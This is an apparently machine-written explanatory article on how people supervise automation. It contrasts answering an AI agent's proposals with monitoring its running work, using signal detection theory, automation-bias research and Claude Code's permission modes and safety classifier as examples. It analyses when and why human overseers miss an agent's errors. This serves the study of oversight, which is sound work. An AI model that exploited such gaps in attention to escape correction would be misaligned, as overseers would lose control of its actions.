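# Supervising Automation and Answering Its Proposals: What Laboratory Studies Show About Real Monitoring

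## Two jobs: answering a machine's proposals and supervising its work

Automation is the use of machines to sense, decide or act in place of people. It rarely removes people from the work entirely. Pilots watch autopilots, radiologists review the marks that software places on scans, control-room operators monitor plants that mostly run themselves, and programmers watch an AI system edit their code. Research on this kind of work began in human factors, the field that fits equipment to the people who use it. Computer scientists now study it too, under names such as human-AI decision-making and human oversight.

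Most of the work people do with automation falls into two jobs, answering proposals and supervising. In the first, the machine gives a person a single recommendation or request for approval, called an isolated proposal, which the person must accept or reject. In the second, the machine works by itself for minutes, hours or a whole shift, and the person has to notice unaided when something needs attention. Monitoring means checking an automated system over time in this way, with no signal that a check is due. An automation failure, which can occur in either job, is any occasion on which the machine acts wrongly, advises wrongly or gives no alert or advice when it should. The failure rate is the share of occasions on which this happens.

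### One coding agent in both roles

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an AI agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a programming agent called Claude Code. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why a web shop sometimes charges customers twice.

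In what Anthropic's documentation calls Manual mode, the agent asks the programmer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and waits for an answer. It might ask to run the shop's tests, then to change eleven lines in one file, then to install a package. Much of the information the programmer needs to answer is on the screen.

In auto mode the routine prompts disappear. A separate model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks some of them, such as those that go beyond what the user asked for. The programmer can watch the log and interrupt at any time. Suppose that after thirty-five minutes the agent mistakes the cause of the double charge and starts to rewrite a rounding function that worked. Each edit looks reasonable and no rule forbids it. The programmer, who has been answering mail, has to look up at roughly the right moment, recall the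 task, recognise that the new direction is wrong and stop the agent. The program is then half-altered, and somebody must repair it or roll it back.

The model may be equally capable whether the user answers its proposals or supervises its work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate choice by the developer and need not follow from capability. Claude Code is an example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a product that asked for approval by default. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless someone sets them otherwise, so the user's default job has changed from answering to supervising. Older systems allow the same change. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) point out in *The Human Side of Automation* that the operator of a Patriot air defence battery hands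 control to the computer when changing from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

### Supervisory control and its five roles

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the job of supervising a machine "supervisory control." He was working on spacecraft, which nobody on Earth can steer in real time because signals take minutes or hours to arrive. He proposed that people on the ground set the goals and a computer on board handle the moment-to-moment control. In Sheridan's 1992 definition, which Hawley and colleagues quote, one or more operators continually program, and receive information from, a computer that is connected to the task through sensors and effectors.

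A workshop of the US National Research Council had already defined supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*). In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop: it acts, senses the effect and corrects itself, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. The broad sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display or turn a command into detailed actions, and some of these mainly give advice. The term therefore did not clearly separate advising from acting, even at the start. The narrower idea is the useful one for questions about monitoring, because it describes work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it run and intervenes when needed.

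In the 1984 report's simplest case, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The decision is very easy, but the lift does not prompt the operator to make it, so an operator who was looking the other way would not have made it.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, and the programmer with the double-charging shop fills all of them:

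- **Planning** is deciding what the machine should do and how far to trust it with the task. The programmer settles on the goal and decides that the agent may touch the test system but not the live shop.
- **Teaching**, which the 1984 report calls instructing, is putting the plan into a form the machine can execute, here a written request and some permission rules.
- **Monitoring** is watching the normally running system to see whether it is doing well, with small adjustments on the way.
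- **Intervening** is breaking into the automatic work to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
- **Learning** is drawing on experience so that the next plan is better. A programmer who has once lost a rounding function will protect that file next time.

The supervisor's roles form nested loops. Monitoring leads back to more monitoring within seconds or minutes, an intervention usually ends in new instructions, and learning feeds back into planning over a much longer time. A person answering an isolated proposal does only a small part of this work, making one judgment after somebody else has made the plan and the machine has set the timing.

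Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a system at once, because the system is complex and acts partly by itself. This makes monitoring hard. The supervisor has to sample, deciding where to look and how often before there is any sign of trouble. Good sampling depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

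| Feature | Answering isolated proposals | Supervising a running system |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the episode | The machine, by presenting an item | The person, by deciding to look, unless an alarm sounds |
| Does a prompt mark the moment to judge? | Yes | Usually no |
| How often failures occur | Often enough in experiments to fill a session with examples; in use it depends on the product | Seldom in mature systems; often in many short experiments |
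| Other work that competes | Often none in the laboratory; the item has the person's attention | Common: other displays, other tasks, conversation |
| How long the task lasts | Seconds or minutes per item | Minutes to a full shift |
| Does the situation change meanwhile? | Usually not; the case waits for an answer | Yes, and delay can make a failure worse |
| Must the person take over? | Rarely; accepting or rejecting ends the episode | Sometimes, and from a state that the machine has produced |

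Only the top two rows of the table define the difference between the two jobs. The other rows describe conditions that usually accompany each job, and an experimenter can change any one of them. A hospital doctor may answer proposals while three other patients wait, and a laboratory participant may monitor a simulated engine that fails repeatedly within ten minutes. So when a study finds that people do worse at monitoring than at answering, the cause may be the missing prompt, but it may also be rarer failures or a competing task.

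Approving commands for an hour can also become more like supervision. The fortieth request to run a test is a separate proposal, but it comes after thirty-nine harmless ones. Anthropic's engineers call the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The prompt still appears at the right moment, but the user may approve it without reading it.

### Errors of action and errors of silence

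People who depend on automation can make two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation or alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out. Researchers treat both as signs of automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of looking at the other evidence. Hawley and colleagues credit the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with observing in 1996 that automated decision-making can make operators less attentive to sources that contradict it.

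Which of these errors a person can make depends on the task. If every trial of an experiment presents a recommendation, even careless participants have little chance to make an omission error. Software that marks suspicious regions on a scan allows both errors, since a radiologist can believe a false mark or miss a tumour that the software didn't mark. For the programmer supervising the agent, omission is the main danger, because there was no alert about the change to the rounding function, and the programmer could easily be reassured by the lack of a warning from the classifier.

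A related distinction applies to behaviour whether or not it turns out to be mistaken. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) separates two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the machine gives an alert or recommendation, and reliance, which is taking no action because the machine has reported nothing. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, for reasons explained below in the discussion of the AI literature.

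The two responses deserve different amounts of confidence, even towards one device. Take a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, a condition that can stop the engine. Suppose that ice forms on 20 flights in 1,000, that the light comes on for 18 of them, and that it also comes on falsely for 49 of the other 980. A pilot who sees the light has an 18 in 67 chance, about 27%, of really having ice. A pilot who sees no light is free of ice on 931 flights out of 933, or 99.8%. In general, if hazards have base rate $p$, and the device detects a share $h$ of them and gives false alarms on a share $f$ of safe occasions, then

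$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p) + (1-h)p}$$

Compliance should follow the upper quantity, and reliance on silence should follow the lower one. Both quantities depend on $p$, which an experimenter chooses. If an experimenter tests the same light in a laboratory where half of all flights have ice, so that there are enough cases to count, an alert is now right 95% of the time and silence only 90% of the time, even though the light works exactly as before. A participant who learns to obey the alerts and double-check the silences has learned a policy that is sensible in the laboratory but would be poor in the aircraft.

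Studies of AI advice mostly use "reliance" in a different sense from Meyer's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes reliance as something researchers observe when people accept or reject an AI system's recommendations. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Meyer would call nearly all of this compliance. A finding that people over-rely on AI is therefore usually about commission errors in response to explicit advice. It usually doesn't cover how people behave when the system is silent, which is most of a supervisor's job.

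### Two research traditions

The two jobs have separate vocabularies partly because researchers studied them in different kinds of experiments. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey observed that researchers had mostly studied automation complacency in supervisory control and automation bias in decision support. Complacency means checking automation less than its fallibility warrants, and so missing failures or noticing them late. A typical complacency study has participants watch an automated process while doing other tasks, and counts the failures they detect. Studies of automation bias typically give participants a decision aid and count the wrong recommendations they follow and the events they miss when the aid fails to alert them.

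This division makes it easy to compare results wrongly. Some of the difference between bias and complacency comes from the tasks that each group of researchers set, but a reader who learns that both are common may take them for two separate weaknesses of the human mind. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and present the rate at which people accept wrong proposals in a decision-support study as the rate at which supervisors overlook failures. The first rate is a share of the wrong proposals that people were shown, and the second is a share of all the failures that occurred, including those that happened while nobody was looking.

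### Arrangements in between

Many real systems combine the two jobs. Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts autonomously and ignores the operator. The middle levels matter most here. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator, and at level 8 it informs the operator only if asked.

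The display may look much the same at levels 5 and 6, with a proposed action and a button beside it, but doing nothing has a different effect. At level 5, a distracted operator holds up the work, which is irritating but usually safe. At level 6, the same distraction lets the action through, as it would in supervision, even though the operator still gets a prompt, as with an isolated proposal.

Approval can also cover a whole plan instead of a single step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent presents its plan first, and the user can edit it, approve it or send it back before the agent changes any code. Anthropic introduced the mode because a task with dozens of steps produces dozens of approval prompts, which users sometimes tune out. After approving the plan, the user can let the agent run and step in at any point, so the user answers one large proposal and then supervises the work. Reviewing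 a plan lets the user judge strategy, where people often have the most to contribute. But approving a sound plan doesn't protect against mistakes the agent makes later in carrying it out.

A person can also review work after it is finished. Another Claude Code setting lets the agent edit files in its working directory without asking, for users who would rather inspect the changes afterwards. As with a proposal, the reviewer knows when to judge, and the situation doesn't change in the meantime. But the work may run to thousands of lines, and rejecting it can't undo an irreversible action, such as sending a message. Organisations also review results over longer periods. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look at a system's results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign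 it to prevent future harm.

### What may carry over from one job to the other

External validity is how far a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings. For supervisory control, Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that an experiment should produce the performance that would occur in actual operations under the same conditions. One obstacle they saw was that psychology had many results on decisions in static, discrete tasks, whereas operators of real systems make decisions while the situation is changing. Another was that a normally rare emergency is no longer rare when an experimenter schedules it in a simulator, so participants may behave differently.

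Participants' experience and training also matter. The 1984 report warned against giving novices weighty, unfamiliar, one-off decisions and expecting them to choose like professionals who must live with the consequences. One of its contributors, the Dutch engineer Henk Stassen, estimated that a typical participant needs at least 100 to 400 hours of experience to develop the control strategies of a trained operator. For very simple tasks, five hours may be enough for most of the learning. Recent AI research has largely gone without such preparation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Novices may fairly represent the public using a consumer product, but they are a weak basis for claims about control-room staff.

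The distinction matters in practice because rules and frameworks tend to use one word for both jobs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues define such oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. They intend the definition to cover autonomous vehicles as well as medical and judicial decisions. Their example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. That radiologist has a document to judge and a reason to open it, while a person overseeing a moving vehicle has neither and may have only seconds to take over.

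Whether a conclusion about one job holds for the other depends largely on the step at which people fail. To catch the agent's mistake, the programmer had to look, recognise the edit as wrong, and act in time. An experiment with isolated proposals puts each one in front of the participants, so it tests recognition but not whether they would have looked. If they cannot tell a bad edit from a good one under those conditions, a supervisor with the same knowledge and display will probably struggle too. Good results are much weaker evidence about supervision, because someone who is excellent at recognising errors may still be reading mail when one occurs. Remedies have the same limit. An explanation beside each recommendation, for example, may improve people's answers but do nothing for someone who has not looked at the screen for ten minutes.

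## Theory: why the two jobs can produce different error rates

A person who stops an automation failure has got through four steps. The person looked in the right place while there was still time, noticed that something was off, understood what it meant, and then did something that worked. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{look in time}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{look}) \times P(\text{understand} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{act effectively} \mid \text{understand})$$

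The vertical bar means "given that", and each factor covers only the failures for which every earlier step succeeded. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so an expert who never looks stops no failures. Someone who succeeds at each of the four steps nine times in ten stops only 66% of failures.

An isolated proposal sets the first factor close to 1 and often removes the last one. For example, if the coding agent has to ask before it rewrites the rounding function, the programmer clicks "no" and has nothing to repair. The last factor still applies in some cases, as when a doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis and still has to find the right one. When it doesn't apply, only noticing and understanding remain, and an accept-or-reject experiment measures those two together.

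Even these middle factors may differ between the jobs. A participant can study a proposal for a minute with the relevant evidence beside it, while a supervisor may glance at the log for two seconds.

### Looking too late

Suppose a supervisor checks a display every 60 seconds, and a failure becomes irreversible 20 seconds after it starts. If failures are equally likely to start at any point between two checks, only the third that start in the last 20 seconds before a check are still reversible when the supervisor looks. Suppose also that the supervisor notices 84% of the failures they look at, and always understands and fixes those at once. The supervisor then catches 0.84 × 1/3, or 28%, of all failures. With the same skill and the same trust in the machine, that person would catch 84% if the machine presented each failure as a proposal.

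If a supervisor checks every $T$ seconds, has a window of $W$ seconds and needs $a$ seconds to act, the chance of looking in time is $(W-a)/T$, up to a maximum of 1. With a 20-second window and one check a minute, needing 5 seconds to stop the machine lowers this chance from one in three to one in four, and the supervisor catches 21%. Irregular checks at the same average rate do worse than regular ones because some bunch together and leave long gaps. If checks come at random moments, once a minute on average, and stopping the machine takes no time, the chance that at least one falls within the 20 seconds is $1 - e^{-1/3}$, about 28%, instead of one in three, and the share caught drops to 24%.

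By the same formula, perfect noticing would raise the share of failures caught from 28% to 33%, while checking every 30 seconds would double it to 56%. If failures took two minutes to become irreversible, each would get at least one timely check. So on this factor, watching a slow process can be almost as easy as answering proposals.

Few supervisors check at regular intervals. The programmer may look up when the agent starts on the payment code, which improves the odds of catching a failure, or may get absorbed in a long email and miss one. Checks also take time. If a failure occurs once in 160 working hours, a check every minute means 9,600 checks per failure. A supervisor can sensibly look less often than that, and even one who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. The psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection against those who took missed failures as proof of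 complacency.

### Rare failures and the ideal observer

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence, deals with what happens after the person has looked. It assumes that every item gives some impression of wrongness. Faulty items look more wrong on average, but some look harmless, and some sound items look suspicious. In the simplest version, the strength of this impression follows a bell curve for each kind of item, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At $d' = 0$ the person can't tell the two kinds apart, and at $d' = 2$ the curves overlap only moderately.

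The person must also decide how strong an impression has to be before objecting. This threshold is the criterion, and $\beta$ expresses it as a likelihood ratio. With $\beta = 9$, the person objects only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the item is faulty as if it is sound. A correct objection is a hit, and an objection to a sound item is a false alarm.

An ideal observer, a mathematical benchmark that makes the best possible use of the evidence, sets the criterion by how common failures are and what each error costs. Let $p$ be the failure rate, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm. Then

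$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}, \qquad c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c^*\right), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c^*\right)$$

Here $c^*$ is the position of the ideal cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and $\Phi$ converts a position on a bell curve into the share of cases below it. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement on people working with automated aids, gives the version in which both kinds of error are equally bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a fuller version that also includes the value of correct responses.

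Suppose an observer has $d' = 2$, the failure rate is 10% and the costs are equal. Sound items outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so $\beta^* = 9$. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, and dividing it by $d'$ gives a cutoff of 1.10. The hit rate is $\Phi(1 - 1.10)$, or 46%. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

| Failure rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
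|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% |

The observer is equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones in every row. Missing 99.3% of failures minimises total errors, which is the best result if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Among 100,000 items with 100 failures, this observer makes about 100 errors, nearly all of them misses. With the criterion from the 50% condition, the observer would catch 84 of the failures but raise almost 16,000 false alarms.

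A miss and a false alarm are seldom equally bad where a failure can kill somebody or wipe a database. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal hit rate recovers to 44%. The observer then raises about 1,570 false alarms to catch 44 failures, so roughly 36 of every 37 objections are mistaken. An organisation that complains about each needless stop in effect makes false alarms worse for the overseer, and a sensible overseer will respond by stopping the machine less often.

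People in laboratory detection tasks usually shift their criterion in the right direction as targets become rarer, but not as far as an ideal observer would. Engineering psychologists call this "sluggish beta". If misses and false alarms count equally, someone who shifts the criterion half as far as the ideal observer would catch 67% of failures at a 10% failure rate and 23% at 0.1%, compared with 46% and 0.7% for the ideal observer. The table is therefore a poor forecast of human hit rates, but hit rates do fall as targets become rarer. Mammogram readers, for example, miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare.

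Sensitivity may not stay fixed either. In vigilance studies, people watch for infrequent signals over long periods, and they often detect fewer as the watch goes on. A review by MITRE, a US research organisation, includes a 1974 proposal by Goodenough and Metz that this decline is a fall in $d'$, but other researchers dispute that explanation. If $d'$ did fall from 2 to 1.5, the ideal hit rate at a 10% failure rate would drop from 46% to 24%.

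Rare errors can affect performance in either job. A programmer who answers forty permission requests, of which perhaps one is bad, has good reason to set a high criterion for rejecting a request, even though each one arrives with a prompt. Only in monitoring can a person also look too late. A supervisor who faces a 10% failure rate, uses the ideal criterion and checks in time for one failure in three catches about 15% of failures. The same person would catch 84% of the wrong proposals in an experiment that presented single proposals, half of them wrong.

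Experimenters have a good statistical reason to make failures common. A single failure per session gives a hit rate of either 0 or 1, and neither yields a finite $d'$. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of failures. With one failure, the corrected hit rate is 75% or 25%, and that one response changes the estimate of $d'$ by about 1.35. With twenty failures, one more or one fewer hit typically changes the estimate by less than 0.2. So an experiment with many failures can measure sensitivity well, but its raw hit rate is specific to the failure rate that the experimenter chose.

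### What an alert does to the criterion

A second machine helps many supervisors, such as the coding agent's classifier. Its output should move the criterion too. A failure is more likely after an alert, so the supervisor should need less further evidence to act than when there is no alert. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out this rule, in which the user has one criterion for when there is an alert and another for when there is none.

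Suppose 10% of the agent's actions are faulty, and the classifier flags 84% of the faulty actions and 16% of the sound ones. The programmer examines every action, has $d' = 2$, and makes errors unrelated to the classifier's. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal programmer confirms 77% of the faulty actions that the classifier flagged and finds 18% of those it did not flag. Overall, the programmer catches 67% of the faulty actions, compared with 46% without the classifier, at about the same false-alarm rate.

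The aid has therefore helped the programmer, who still misses more than four in five of the failures it did not flag. A researcher who counted those misses as omission errors would find a high rate in someone who was using the evidence perfectly. To show automation bias, a study has to find more omissions than the aid's reliability justifies, or that people did not check the other evidence when it was worth checking. In the terms of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, over-reliance is a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is one that is too strict.

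### From single judgments to continuous watching

Theorists of AI oversight have extended signal detection theory from single judgments to the whole job of monitoring. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues built on that account in their 2026 framework, in which overseers search for cues and gather evidence until it justifies intervening.

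Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention has two more preconditions. The overseer must have the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a workable intervention must exist at that moment. Interpretation corresponds to the step of understanding, and the two preconditions for intervention together correspond to effective action. In the framework, the perceived costs of errors and interventions influence interpretation, much as costs set the criterion in the equations above.

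The framework has no separate entry for the first factor, looking in time; it covers delays under availability and lapses of attention under detection. But a log can show the right line at the right second while the programmer is reading mail, and a clearer display won't help someone who isn't facing it. Keeping the first factor separate makes such cases easier to identify.

Signal detection theory is also harder to apply to continuous watching, because it requires a count of the occasions on which the person correctly did nothing, and an hour at a control panel has no natural number of them. Suppose an operator catches 84% of failures and intervenes needlessly ten times in an hour. If the researcher divides the hour into one-minute slices, the false-alarm rate is about 17% and $d'$ is about 2.0. With ten-second slices, the same behaviour gives a false-alarm rate of about 3% and a $d'$ of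 about 2.9. Researchers therefore can't compare a $d'$ from a monitoring study with one from a proposal study unless they justify their choice of slice.

### Attention as a common cause

The argument so far has separated the two jobs, but Parasuraman and Manzey wanted to bring the two research traditions together. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they analysed the mental processes involved in studies of both phenomena and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention playing the central part in both.

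In their integrated model, a person's inclination to leave automation unchecked depends on features of the automation, the person and the situation. Reliable automation, a trusting attitude and a heavy workload all increase it. This inclination leads the person to give less attention to the raw evidence. Because the automation is usually right, this usually causes no harm, which strengthens the habit. When the automation does fail, the person may miss a problem that it didn't report or follow advice that the neglected evidence would have contradicted. Experiencing a failure makes the person more careful.

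The claim that an isolated proposal sets the model's first factor close to 1 has a weakness, because the prompt brings the person to the proposal but not necessarily to the evidence behind it. A programmer can read a request to change eleven lines and approve it without opening the file. A radiologist can inspect the region that the software marked and skim the rest of the scan. Someone who answers proposals can therefore fail to look at the relevant evidence, much as a supervisor can.

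If both jobs depend on the same allocation of attention, a finding about one can suggest what will happen in the other. Suppose an experiment finds that fewer people open the underlying record when a label calls the system "99% accurate". Researchers would then have good reason to expect that the label also makes supervisors check less often, and to test whether it does. They couldn't use the experiment to predict how much less often, because a drop from 60% to 40% in the share of people who open a record can't be converted into seconds between glances at a control panel.

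The model also does not predict equal error rates, because the situation is one of its inputs. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An experiment that gives participants one proposal at a time and nothing else to do removes that condition, so a low error rate in it is not evidence against complacency elsewhere. Their review does support applying some conclusions to different groups of people. They found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and reported that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

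### What an artificial experiment can establish

The psychologist Douglas Mook offered a different defence of laboratory work in *In defense of external invalidity* (1983). He accepted that the tasks are artificial but denied that this is always a fault, because researchers often do not intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, or whether people behave in the laboratory as a theory predicts they will there.

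Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, uses the example of a wet road to show that an observation can help decide between theories because it is unlike the original case. One theory is that it rained, and another is that somebody washed the road. Wet streets in the next town resemble the wet road, but either theory could account for them. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree favour rain, even though they look nothing like a road.

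Accept-or-reject experiments can test a theory even though nobody works under such conditions. Suppose the theory is that rare failures raise the criterion but don't change sensitivity. A good test gives two groups the same kinds of item, with half of them wrong for one group and one in twenty wrong for the other, and compares $d'$ and $\beta$. A monitoring task would make the result harder to interpret, because people who expect few failures may also look less often. By showing every item, the experimenter holds looking constant and isolates the criterion.

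A regulator can't use the same experiment to estimate what share of failures a power plant's operators will miss. That requires something closer to the farm trials that Chow, following Mook, contrasts with tests of theory. A farmer who wants to know how much a fertiliser will raise the yield needs a trial on similar soil with similar seed. Likewise, anyone who wants a miss rate for a power plant needs operators, displays, workloads and failure rates like the plant's. The claim that human review stops 84% of errors is also about yield, unlike the claim that rarity raises the criterion, which is about a mechanism.

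Chow adds that a difference between two settings is a reason to doubt that a theory applies only if the critic has a theoretical reason why that difference should matter. When the conclusion is an error rate, there is such a reason for the missing prompt and the rarity of failures because, unlike the colour of the laboratory walls, both enter the equations directly.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes social psychologist Greg Mitchell's comparison of laboratory and field results for 217 effects, drawn from 82 meta-analyses across several branches of psychology. Agreement was high overall, but in 30 cases, about 14%, the field result was in the opposite direction. Agreement was by far the best in industrial and organisational psychology, where experimenters often try to reproduce the workplace in the laboratory. Mitchell concluded that researchers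 should judge external validity separately for each finding and setting.

Mook also observed that an artificial setting may strengthen a generalisation. By that reasoning, people who misjudge proposals in a quiet laboratory should do no better as busy supervisors. The inference holds only if the other differences between the two situations don't favour the supervisor, and some may. A trained operator can have a higher $d'$ than a volunteer, and has far more to lose from a miss. In the worked example, increasing the penalty for a miss a hundredfold raised the ideal hit rate from 0.7% to 44%.

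## Experiments in which people answer single recommendations

Most experiments on answering proposals follow the same plan. The researcher collects cases with known answers, such as X-rays, loan applications or quiz questions, and prepares a machine's suggestion for each. Many of the suggestions are wrong, because the researcher planted errors or chose a machine that makes many. A participant reads the instructions, perhaps practises for a few minutes, and then sees the first case with the suggestion beside it. The next case, which is unrelated, appears only after the participant has answered. The session ends after twenty or thirty answers, and the participant has no other work to do during it.

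Researchers use unrelated cases so that they can shuffle the order, and they require an answer to each case so that the data have no gaps. They plant errors because sessions are short. If a machine erred on 1% of cases and each participant answered thirty, about three in four participants would never see a wrong suggestion.

### Word puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran an experiment with 290 people in the United Kingdom, recruited online. The task was a word puzzle meant to represent a forensic analyst deciding whether digital evidence points to a suspect. In each trial, participants saw 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. Benk and Miller generated the AI's output in advance with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and calibrated it to be right 70% of the time, so it made about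 six errors in the 20 trials. Participants got feedback on only the first ten trials. The median session took 35 minutes.

One group worked without AI, and the other four each had a different form of help. The table gives the change in these four groups' criterion for answering that the theme was present. A negative number means a group needed less evidence to give that answer than the group without AI did.

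| Help from the AI | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but all three groups that saw recommendations were more willing to say that the theme was present. In Benk and Miller's model, a plain recommendation lowered the criterion modestly, from 1.16 in the group without AI to 0.97. For a participant with a $d'$ of 1, that would raise hits from about 25% to 32% and false alarms from about 5% to 7%. An analysis of accuracy alone would have missed this change. Participants with a plain recommendation were also the fastest, at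 29 seconds per puzzle, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 49 seconds.

These results are indirect evidence about oversight. The criterion is how much evidence people needed to say "the theme is present", whatever the AI recommended, and Benk and Miller do not report how often people accepted a wrong recommendation. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. But their experts were members of the public who knew more than others about this kind of puzzle, so it is still unclear whether a forensic analyst's standard of evidence would move in the same way.

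### Participants, pay and simulated machines

The puzzle experiment is fairly typical of the field. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials that compared people's decisions with and without an algorithm's help, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. About 75% took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and the rest were in real workplaces or other field settings. More than half concerned medicine. The median trial had 89 participants who made 28 decisions each. Every trial exposed at least some people to the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with exposure or persisted after the help stopped. These figures are approximate because an AI tool did much of the screening and a single human reviewer corrected the extracted data, often heavily.

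In 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI instead of building one. Simulating it lets them control exactly which suggestions are wrong. But a real system's errors tend to cluster, for instance in unusual cases, and an experienced user can learn where to expect them. Planted errors may have no such pattern, or one that is easier to learn. Raees and Papangelis also found that about 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

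In these experiments, money usually stands in for the consequences of a mistake. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies, published up to 2023, that used crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Only 47 of the studies reported both a basic payment and a bonus. In one of these, participants earned $1 for taking part and up to another $1 for accurate forecasts. Researchers mostly gave no reason for the amount they paid. A participant who loses a few cents by accepting bad advice has little reason to be as strict as a doctor or a pilot. Kaur and colleagues argue that pay can replace the imagined stakes as the main motive, and they recommend that researchers choose incentives to suit the question and report their reasons.

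The best-known attempt to measure whether AI help works on average is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's systems, and the gap between person and machine has since changed in many tasks. The two 2026 reviews are more recent, but they cover design methods and measures and don't pool results to estimate an average effect.

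### How wrong advice changes answers

A person who accepts a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, so an experiment needs to compare advised answers with unaided ones to measure the effect of the advice.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared decisions made with and without an automated aid in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Participants chose which friendly unit should engage an enemy target, and in some conditions the aid recommended a choice. Its recommendations were right 80% of the time in some sessions and 60% in others. Participants chose correctly 89% of the time without help, but only 70% of the time when the advice was wrong. Since they erred on 11% of decisions without the aid, wrong advice added about 19 percentage points of error, not the full 30. Participants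 still chose correctly in most of the cases where the advice was wrong, which shows that people in these tasks do not simply obey the aid.

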